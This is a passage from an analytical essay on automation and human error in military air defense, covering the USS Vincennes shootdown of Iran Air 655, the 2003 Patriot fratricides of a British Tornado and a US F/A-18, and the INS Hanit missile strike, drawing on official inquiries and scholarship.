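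According to Fogarty, Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Crist estimates that he really had less than a minute to decide, as the plane approached ten miles. At shorter ranges the ship's missiles were less likely to hit, and Iranian fighters could launch Maverick missiles from as far away as 13 miles. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode under a "hold fire" order.

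### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

A Navy laboratory extracted the data from the ship's tapes, and witnesses from another American warship, USS Sides, confirmed the main points. An official from the Aegis program said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Falling toward the end; several people recalled about 7,800 feet |
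| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | Increasing, to about 445 knots |
| IFF | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Course | Inside the civilian air corridor, about 3.4 nautical miles from its center line | Veering into an attack position |

The true speed would not have shown whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter, because a climbing Airbus normally flies at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. Altitude was better evidence, and Fogarty calls it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

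The tapes do show an altitude of 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling toward the sea. Some of the crew evidently remembered that reading as coming from before the shot. The report's list of channels the ship was taping does not include the internal circuit the crew used to pass altitudes, so the evidence for who said what about a descent comes mostly from memory.

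### How the crew missed correct data

The crew took the IFF code from the wrong aircraft. The supervisor's separate display showed replies only from a band of distances, which he had to move by hand. When he selected the airliner, it was still near the runway, so the band covered Bandar Abbas. He left the band there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. Radio signals were traveling unusually far that morning because of atmospheric conditions, and Fogarty thought that a military plane parked at the airfield had probably sent the Mode II reply. The display may therefore have been working correctly. The tapes showed no Mode II reply from the airliner on the main consoles, where the computer matched each reply to a track.

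The large screens showed a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. To tell whether a plane was climbing, an operator had to select its track, read the altitude on his own console's small readout, and compare it with an earlier number from memory. The same readout also showed range, and Fogarty thought the petty officer might have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself.

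A third explanation is a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides was tracking the same plane as 4131, and at 0948 the Vincennes's computer switched to that number. Three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 on the shared data link for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly aircraft.

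This is less certain than Cox presents it. Fogarty's timeline confirms both changes of number. It also records an operator on the Vincennes selecting 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the "F-14". But the timeline records no question from Rogers about 4474, and Fogarty concluded that no mix-up had occurred, since two aircraft never shared a number at the same time. His reasoning rules out a confusion inside the computer, but a person could still have asked about the airliner by its old number.

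Fogarty also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". The petty officer was already convinced that the plane was an F-14. He thought that the officer coordinating air defense was weak, and he took it on himself to keep everyone informed, eventually by shouting. This could explain why he misread his own screen, but other people had screens too, and Crist points out that the adviser had a readout directly in front of him and would have seen the plane climbing if he had glanced at it.

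Rogers had arranged his team in a way that made such a check less likely. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to his side as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer as coordinator. The adviser also had to handle radio reports about the air and surface situations. The coordinator had trouble even with the firing sequence, repeatedly pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missiles.

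### Whether the crew trusted the machine too much

The crew was wrong about the airliner's altitude, IFF and course, although Aegis's data on all three were correct. In Fogarty's opinion, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The shootdown therefore doesn't fit its reputation as a case of over-trust in a computer, which would require the crew to have accepted false or doubtful information from the system when other evidence should have stopped them.

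The system also did not prompt the crew to fire. No contact set off its automatic alerts during the engagement. One of its rules for automatically labeling aircraft as enemies applied only to contacts flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. The crew themselves had to carry out the steps toward firing.

On the official account, this was under-reliance, because the crew ignored a correct reading on its own displays and made a false engagement. It was an unusual case in that nobody distrusted Aegis or switched it off; the crew relied on one another instead. The adviser explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable, so he may well have trusted Aegis completely and still not looked at it.

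This account holds only if the correct information was on the screens, as the tapes show, and the people who needed it had a fair chance to read it. The second condition is harder to establish because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their consoles. Nobody knows whether the two men misread the airliner's altitude or never looked at it.

A better argument for over-trust concerns the "F-14" label. A person had supplied it, but on the large screen it looked like any other information from the system. Crist wrote that entering it formed a "positive, authoritative identification". If the crew believed the label because it appeared on an Aegis screen, they trusted the system too much, or at least trusted what somebody had typed into it. It is hard to tell whether the screen was the reason, because many of them also heard the identification over the internal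 circuit.

The identification supervisor's mistake is easier to classify. He relied too much on one device, accepting its reply when the main system held contrary evidence, and too little on the main system, which was more reliable. He made both errors within a minute or so, which a single label for the whole crew obscures.

The task force commander, who was not aboard the Vincennes, showed the clearest trust in Aegis. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification himself. Fogarty found that the commander agreed to the engagement partly because he was confident in what Aegis could do, although he was hearing the crew's interpretation over the radio.

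Crowe's endorsement raises a more basic problem for all of these readings. He argued that even without the mistaken F-14 report, the crew would probably have treated the plane the same way, because it would still have been an assumed enemy heading straight for the ship during a battle and not answering. If Crowe was right, reading the displays correctly might not have saved the airliner, and the directive that made every plane from Iran an assumed enemy explains much of what happened.

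The argument relies heavily on the aircraft's silence, which was poor evidence because an airliner was likely to be silent, just as an attacking fighter would be. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

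Crowe also neglects the base rate. Fogarty lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, though some were legs of the same trip. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous week. Before considering other evidence, the crew had reason to think a plane leaving that airport was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gunfight made a fighter more likely, since Iran had sent up F-4s during a battle with American ships in April, but it is hard to say how much more likely. Rogers was still weighing the evidence when he let the plane pass the 20-mile line. A correct report that it was climbing through 11,000 feet might have led him to wait longer, though he had little time left.

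### The designers' share

Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame on the people who designed and bought Aegis. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that studies of military accidents concentrate on how crews and commanders use a system after it enters service, and neglect choices that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier. Developers built Aegis by the "waterfall" method, settling the requirements first, then designing, building and testing the system. With this method, users see the system properly only near the end, when changing it is expensive.

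His main source is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that won the Aegis contract in 1969. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. In the mid-1970s he argued for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic during a battle. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

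Ding also cites a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The report came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews conducted beforehand, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped its findings. The auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when the test threats would come and from where. This supports Ding's view that the Navy had not tested the system under realistic pressure, but it is not direct evidence about the altitude display.

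Ding's explanation holds in this case only if a better display would probably have changed what the crew did. Fogarty and Crowe evidently thought it could help. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". The strongest reason to agree is that the whole command team could have seen this information on the large screens. The officer who suspected a commercial flight could have pointed to it, but Rogers had to depend on one excited petty officer and an adviser who didn't check. Still, Rogers was watching the gunboats and the adviser ignored a number directly in front of him, so they might have ignored a word on a screen as well.

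Ding considers two rival theories of accidents. Under the "normal accidents" theory, failures are bound to happen in very complex systems that leave little time to recover. The track-number confusion, if it happened, looks like such a failure, but Ding replies that designers could have foreseen the danger of changing numbers automatically and added an alert. In the "high reliability" theory, training and organization matter more. In its support, he cites a Newsweek report that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. But he doubts that even a very well-trained crew would have coped easily with the displays.

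Ding also finds more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page official report and none to RCA. As with the Stark, the scope of the inquiry limited whom it could fault. Ding's charge is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, a failing of designers and managers, than to misuse or disuse.

### USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same plane. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard the Vincennes call the plane an F-14. According to Cox, he had his crew warn it by radio and aim a missile-guidance radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react. The plane did not respond to either. It kept climbing and gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and Carlson judged it to be an airliner.

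Fogarty describes Carlson's judgment a little differently. In the official findings, Carlson evaluated the aircraft as "a non-threat" because of how far from the Sides it would pass, the lack of radar signals, precedent, and the F-14's capability against ships. The last reason suggests he thought even an F-14 would pose little danger. If so, he could make the right decision without being sure what the aircraft was. Two members of his crew recognized it as a routine Iranian airline flight and said they told the officer running the ship's defense, who did not remember hearing it.

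Carlson's judgment is good evidence that a competent captain could read the situation correctly with a less advanced ship. It is weaker evidence that Rogers should have done the same, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was crossing its path rather than heading straight for it. If Carlson had been wrong, the Vincennes would have been a more likely target than the Sides.

He also kept his conclusion to himself. Cox writes that Carlson assumed the Vincennes had a better picture because of its Aegis radar. The radar was better, but the crew had misinterpreted what it showed. Carlson's assumption is a better example of over-trust than most of what happened on the Vincennes, and it may have deprived Rogers of the one outside opinion that could have made him hesitate.

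### The decision not to punish

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel had caused the shootdown. He wrote that Iran must share the responsibility because it let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

At the press conference on 19 August, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci conceded that the crew had made mistakes, but said the mistakes had been found to be neither critical nor the result of culpability or negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

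The claim that the mistakes were not critical was more doubtful than Carlucci made it sound. Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent had determined Rogers's decision to fire, because it came only 20 to 30 seconds earlier. Crist thought the adviser's last report, that the plane was descending rapidly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems at least as plausible, since Rogers had waited past the 20-mile line and fired soon after the reports of a descent began.

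Crist's endorsement left the adviser as the most obvious person to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* identified him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig and reported that Fogarty's panel had recommended a letter of censure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gave the reason: he had not adequately verified what he was telling the captain. The letter would not have gone into his personnel file, and the Navy classed it as "non-punitive". Carlucci withdrew it anyway, saying that after so much publicity no letter could be non-punitive. (The newspaper's stories differ on whether the Navy had already issued the letter or only proposed it.)

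So the Pentagon accepted Rogers's reliance on his team as a defense, and then excused the officer whose report he had relied on. Crowe called a captain's reliance on his team "an absolute necessity" in combat. The captain of the Stark had said much the same about his own team, but it did not save his career. The official reason for treating the two captains differently was that the Stark's readiness was poor, whereas Fogarty found the Vincennes's readiness and training satisfactory. Rogers had also made a decision under pressure, while nobody on the Stark decided anything in time. But Fogarty's findings about the inexperienced coordinator and the overloaded adviser suggest that the Vincennes was less well prepared than its ratings indicated. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

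The leniency surprised many naval officers, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper's editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* argued that an inquiry should assign responsibility as well as teach lessons, and objected that this one held no American at fault. It noted that at least one other ship had read the same information correctly. It also doubted that Iran could have warned the airliner in time, since this assumed a fast, centralized link between Iran's gunboats and its civilian airline, and nobody had offered evidence of one.

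Other critics focused on what Rogers did before the seven minutes. According to Cox, some captains of other ships at the scene believed that Rogers's aggressiveness had got him into "a jam of his own making". Earlier that morning, his superior had ordered him back after he took the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station. When the gunboats fired near his helicopter, he turned around again and chased them into Iranian waters. Cox thinks the gunfire was probably a warning and says the pursuit violated standing orders. But Fogarty thought Rogers had applied the rules of engagement properly. The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters while they remained an imminent threat.

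The main excuse for the crew's errors was the stress and time pressure of the gunfight. If Rogers could reasonably have avoided the gunfight, that excuse is weaker for him, though not for the sailors who had to work through it. The public could not properly judge this at first, because censors removed the ship's entry into Iranian waters from the version of the report released in 1988. Crowe had also told reporters shortly after the shootdown that the Vincennes was in international waters, which he later publicly admitted was wrong.

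## The Patriot batteries of 2003: crews trained to trust the system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had labeled as incoming missiles. Two British airmen died in a Tornado bomber on the night of 22 March, and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 died on 2 April. Armed forces call such shootdowns fratricide. Because the Patriot crews acted on wrong readings, rather than overlooking correct ones on their displays as the Vincennes crew had, the shootdowns look much more like over-reliance. It is less clear that the crews had evidence that should have made them doubt the computer.

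### What the computer decided

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers run the engagement. Batteries report to a battalion command post, which the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2* calls the Information and Coordination Central. The command post has two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant.

The software does most of the sorting. According to another manual, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software evaluates every track, works out which are hostile and threatening, ranks those in the order the system should engage them, and shows the operators the results.

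The computer classified a track as a missile by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics, including any IFF reply, with preset criteria. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, explains that the Army had assigned the batteries to stop ballistic missiles in 2003. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The computer's classification therefore mattered a great deal. A crew would normally have left an object alone if the computer classified it as an aircraft, but could shoot if the computer classified it as a missile, with a minute or less to decide.

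Army guidance also favored automatic engagement. Kahn and colleagues cite instructions from 2002 that made it the default and warned how little time a crew has once the system identifies a ballistic missile.

At least some crews knew that a missile symbol could be false. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles, according to a 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database. The operators wondered whether the targets were real.

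### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when the pilot had just begun to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet.

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado started its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply, and the crew launched.

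IFF failed on both the battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, as well as the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator later confirmed that the switches were set correctly. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered a single query during the whole mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, the missing Mode 1 codes made no difference that night, although the inquiry still listed them as a contributory factor.

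The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The inquiry's term for this is "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was largely cut off, not that it fired by itself. According to the inquiry, a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

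The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but it writes that the crew launched the missile and could have delayed firing. This fits a semi-automatic mode, in which a person confirms each shot, better than an automatic one. Kahn and colleagues also write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents. If the Tornado shootdown was one of them, then the safeguard people most often propose for automated weapons, requiring a human to approve each shot, was already in place and did not prevent it.

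Accounts disagree about how long the crew had to object. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The British figure seems better supported because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Both figures could be right if the minute began when the track appeared and the ten seconds began when the computer labeled it a missile, but this is only a guess.

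### The British inquiry's eight causes

The inquiry named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause and listed eight contributory factors. It did not assign these factors to particular people, so the last column below gives only the most likely candidates.

| Factor | What the inquiry found | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile classification criteria | Very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and not just the known threat from Iraq | Software developers and the commanders who accepted the settings |
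| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system labeled a missile | Senior commanders |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Army trainers |
| Autonomous operation | Missing equipment kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture | Deployment planners and the battalion |
| Battery's IFF procedures | No Mode 1 codes loaded | Battalion and battery |
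| Tornado's IFF | Faulty, without the aircrew's knowledge | Royal Air Force engineers and the manufacturer |
| Routes and airspace control | Return procedures took no account of where the batteries were | Air and land planners |
| Instructions to aircrew | Misleading about flying without IFF | Royal Air Force |

The two soldiers in the van had little influence over any of these. They might have pressed for the Mode 1 codes, but the inquiry suspected the poor link to the battalion had made the codes hard to get. The inquiry found that the crew "had complied with extant self-defence Rules of Engagement". Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

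On the same day, officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, announced their own conclusion that the failure of the aircraft's transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify it, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, but five of its eight factors concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. A silent transponder was so dangerous partly because the computer treated silence as evidence of a missile, and because the other criteria were loose enough for a bomber coming in to land to meet them.

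In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) reanalyzed the accident using a method for finding missing controls at every level of an organization. He argues that investigators who trace a chain of events tend to stop once they reach an operator they can blame, and he deliberately sets blame aside. This approach is a sensible way to find out what needs fixing, but it does not settle whether the crew should have doubted the symbol. The British inquiry partly anticipated the approach by looking well beyond the crew.

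### From the Tornado to the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, units began putting their launchers in standby while leaving their engagement computers in automatic. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could fire.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command post, which also labeled the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it was under attack. The operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post ordered two missiles launched.

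Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the predicted position, found no missile there, and homed in on Lieutenant Nathan White's nearby F/A-18.

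Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a third account, from a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

Central Command and Hawley may disagree less about the order than it seems, because someone writing a summary could easily describe an order to ready the launchers, which then caused a launch, as an order to launch. Lewis's version is harder to reconcile with theirs, since nobody has to approve a recommendation in automatic mode. Hawley's account is the most specific, and he studied the inquiry documents for the Army. But he published it almost 14 years after the event, and Central Command did not explain in its summary how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

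The versions lead to different judgments of the tactical director. If he ordered a launch, he relied on a false label. If he meant only to prepare for one, he still believed the label, but his fatal error was about which mode the batteries were in. Hawley thinks he either didn't know they were in automatic or forgot in the heat of the moment. An operator can make that error without trusting the computer very much.

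In Central Command's account, the operators also gave too much weight to their agreement. Suppose each battery mistakes a plane for a missile one time in 200. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same plane only one time in 40,000, so a second report is very strong confirmation. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software. If the same feature of the plane's flight or the same interference caused both errors, the second report added almost no evidence.

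### Why standby did not prevent the second shootdown

Standby did put a human action between the computer's choice and the launch, but that action wasn't a decision about a particular target. A soldier returning a launcher to ready may think he is only preparing to fire, a mistake he wouldn't make if he were approving a shot. The tactical director also gave his order at the battalion, while the engagement computers that would act on it were at the batteries, and he had to remember which mode they were in.

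In 1987, the crew of the Coontz could prepare their weapons without any risk of firing. The tactical director seems to have wanted to do the same, but the Patriot batteries no longer had a safe way to do so.

Standby also did not give crews better information for a second look. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Links between the different air defense systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 crews saw a phantom track, even perfect IFF might not have helped, because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

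The Army later gave operators a better control, called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says it requires their explicit consent before the system engages a track. This removes the confusion between preparing and firing. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew appears to have approved the shot.

The immediate reaction to the F/A-18 shootdown was much stricter. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defense. Each shot now needed specific Air Force approval, which often took longer than a ballistic missile allows. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that "luckily" no more ballistic missiles came. If one had got through, critics could have blamed the Air Force for keeping a working defense from firing, much as the Navy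 had blamed the Stark's officers for a defense that was not ready.

### Crews as supervisors

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. They did not engage another six because of where those missiles were going to land, according to a spokeswoman cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Relying on the computer was reasonable for missile defense.

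The board found that the system ran largely automatically and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". This approach suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the rest of the war. In 30 days the batteries had nine ballistic missiles to engage among some 41,000 coalition flights, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

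Hawley calculates that 18 percent of US Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides, two out of 11. Measured against all 41,000 flights, the rate of mistaken shootdowns was about one in 20,000. Hawley's figure is the more useful guide to whether an operator should have believed a missile symbol, because it leaves out the thousands of flights that the computer never mistook for a missile. The record is worse for anti-radiation missiles, since the only target those units engaged as one was the Tornado. These numbers are very small, and no crew could have known them beforehand. But commanders knew that friendly aircraft would greatly outnumber Iraqi missiles, and they could have set tighter criteria for that reason.

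In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the fratricides. In his email, he described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the problem through Patriot's 25 years of development. As the Army added automation, the crew's job changed from operating the weapon to supervising a computer that operated it. A supervisor has to notice when the computer is wrong, which takes more knowledge of the system than following its prompts. The Army nevertheless kept training crews with routine drills and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but nobody added this to the crews' training.

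The Army's own board of inquiry was just as critical, concluding that Patriot was too lethal a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard" (quoted in Hawley).

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call the supervisor's position a "Catch-22". Designers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than a person, and then rely on a person to correct the computer. Hawley and colleagues also define positive human control more strictly than consent mode. They require a firing decision to come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation, so pressing a button to approve a shot isn't necessarily control.

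Hawley had been warning the Army about automatic mode since at least 1992, so the fratricides confirmed what he already believed. His conclusions therefore call for some caution, but the Defense Science Board and the Army's board reached similar ones about training. *Machine Failing* also includes the fratricides among four cases in which it blames accidents partly on how the military develops software. Although Hawley calls the crews' behavior automation misuse, he warns against blaming them too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

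### What the crews could have done

The Tornado inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed as it continued its approach, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew had no way of knowing this. Their training had covered neither the specific threat from Iraq nor how to recognize a false alarm.

It is also hard to say what should have made the crew suspicious. Coalition aircraft were constantly flying in and out of Kuwait, which was a general reason for doubt, but all the evidence on this particular track seemed to point to a missile. Jovchevski and colleagues excuse an operator who had no readily accessible evidence that the machine was wrong. By that standard, the crew was probably not negligent and may not have shown automation bias.

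If the symbol had been correct, waiting would have been dangerous. A hit could have killed the crew and left the troops they were protecting open to ballistic missiles. A missile flying at Mach 2 covers six or seven kilometers in ten seconds, and the interceptor needs time to reach it. If the crew had a full minute, they might have watched the track for half of it and still had time to fire, but if they had less than ten seconds, any useful delay would probably have left them too little time. Whether waiting was reasonable therefore depends largely on how much time they had, which Hawley and the inquiry disagree about.

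The rules apparently allowed the crew to wait, since the inquiry describes them as permitting the battery to fire in self-defense, not requiring it. But waiting would have gone against the crew's training to engage early. If they had waited and the Tornado had landed safely, probably nobody outside the van would have heard about it, but if a missile had destroyed the radar, investigators would have found that the crew had ignored a correct warning. Firing was easier to defend whether the target was a missile or a friendly aircraft. Even after this crew shot down a friendly aircraft, both governments accepted that it had followed its rules.

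The most defensible course was probably to ask the neighboring battery about the track while preparing to fire, and to set a deadline for deciding. This uses the available time without giving up the shot. It depends on the crew knowing how long it has, getting an answer from someone who knows more, and being able to prepare without firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado could reach others only by relay, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown could not ready his launchers without risking a launch.

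The tactical director could still have aborted the Patriot missile in flight, and the Army's board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. He has a point, because the director would have had to reverse his judgment within moments of a launch he may not have intended, while the crews still believed that a missile was coming. But the board asked only whether he should have noticed evidence he already had. That is a fair question if the evidence was clear at the time, but Hawley does not describe the evidence.

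### Blame without punishment

Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. More than a year after the shootdown, it said nobody had been charged or disciplined, the American Forces Press Service reported.

The findings on the F/A-18 were less favorable. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators concluded soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. According to Hawley, who thought the reprimand was unwarranted, the Army's board recommended giving the tactical director a general officer reprimand for not stopping the engagement. But in December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone. Apparently nobody acted on the recommendation.

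Dennis White, the pilot's father and an Air Force veteran who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told the newspaper he did not want anyone punished and did not hold "these young men" responsible.

### Patriot compared with Aegis

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the Army and the Navy used them differently. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy toward the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, even when the system is in an automatic mode, and Navy training material places the responsibility on them. The Army gave the job to two soldiers in a van, made automatic engagement the default and taught them to trust the system.

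This contrast in policy helps explain the different errors. The Patriot crews accepted a false label from the computer, while the Vincennes's crew entered a false label themselves and overlooked the computer's correct data. The contrast does not show which policy is safer, because Kahn and colleagues compare only three shootdowns, and the Vincennes's crew had several minutes to study an aircraft flying at less than 400 knots. A proper comparison would also count the contacts each service handled correctly.

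After the war the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser. The reasoning was that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. More people will help only if they check the evidence separately. On the Vincennes, one man's mistaken identification spread through a crowded room, and in Central Command's account of the F/A-18, two batteries and a command post reinforced one another's mistake. In a 2006 test of the new arrangement and improved software, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team linked this to poor training.

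The Army also changed its policy on when crews use automatic mode. A later Army manual, cited by Brookings, lets crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic. The rule still depends on how the computer labels a target. In 2003 the computers labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the track in the F/A-18 shootdown a ballistic missile, so the manual-only rule would not have protected either plane.

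## INS Hanit, 2006, and the Tel Aviv drone, 2024: defenses off or not used

Like the Stark, the Israeli corvette INS Hanit took a missile hit while its defenses were idle. A Hezbollah missile struck the ship off Beirut on the evening of 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with the Lebanese movement, and killed four sailors. About an hour earlier, one of the ship's officers had switched off a system designed to stop such missiles. On 19 July 2024, a drone from Yemen killed a man in Tel Aviv after Israel's air force had followed it for about six minutes. Defenses were available, but nobody had classified the drone as a threat.

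### The state of the Hanit's defenses

The Hanit was a small ship with heavy missile defenses. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists 64 Barak interceptor missiles, a Phalanx gun, jamming equipment, and more chaff and decoys for the ship's size than any other warship carried. *Committee* (Kessner, 2006), an article in Defense Daily, cites industry and defense sources who believed that any one of the ship's "four rings of defense," if on and working, could have defeated the missile. The industry sources had an interest in this view because the Barak's makers had foreign customers following the case.

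The Barak was off. According to Globes (2006), the Navy had its missile ships' systems in standby, not ready to fire. One of the main radars for identifying aircraft and missiles also had a fault. In *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, Greenberg reports that the radar kept running but that the crew did not tell the captain about the fault, which would have kept the ship in port if found before sailing. In a later article, Greenberg writes that an officer had shut the radar down. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much the Hanit could have detected.

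The Navy's first investigation, which Globes summarized, found that the ship's systems detected the missile but the operators had only 20 seconds to identify it. A missile flying at Mach 0.9 takes about 50 seconds to cover the 16 kilometers from the shore, so the Navy was probably counting from detection.

### Who switched off the defenses

The Navy's explanation changed over the following months. The day after the attack, it said it had known of no missile threat in the area and had left the interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, writes that the system could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft. Navy sources told him they would have turned it on if they had known what Hezbollah had.

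In September, the U.S. Naval Institute wrote that the captain had "apparently" turned off some automated systems because of the air activity. But in November a committee under Nir Maor, a reserve brigadier general, found that another officer had turned them off without telling the captain. The Jerusalem Post first called him a senior officer, but later reports agree that he was a junior one. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* quotes a description of him as the electronic warfare systems officer.

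These accounts cannot all be right. If Navy policy had kept the Barak off from the start, the officer could not have switched it off an hour before the attack. Perhaps the ship had been running the system with automatic firing disabled, and the officer then shut it down completely, but no published finding confirms this.

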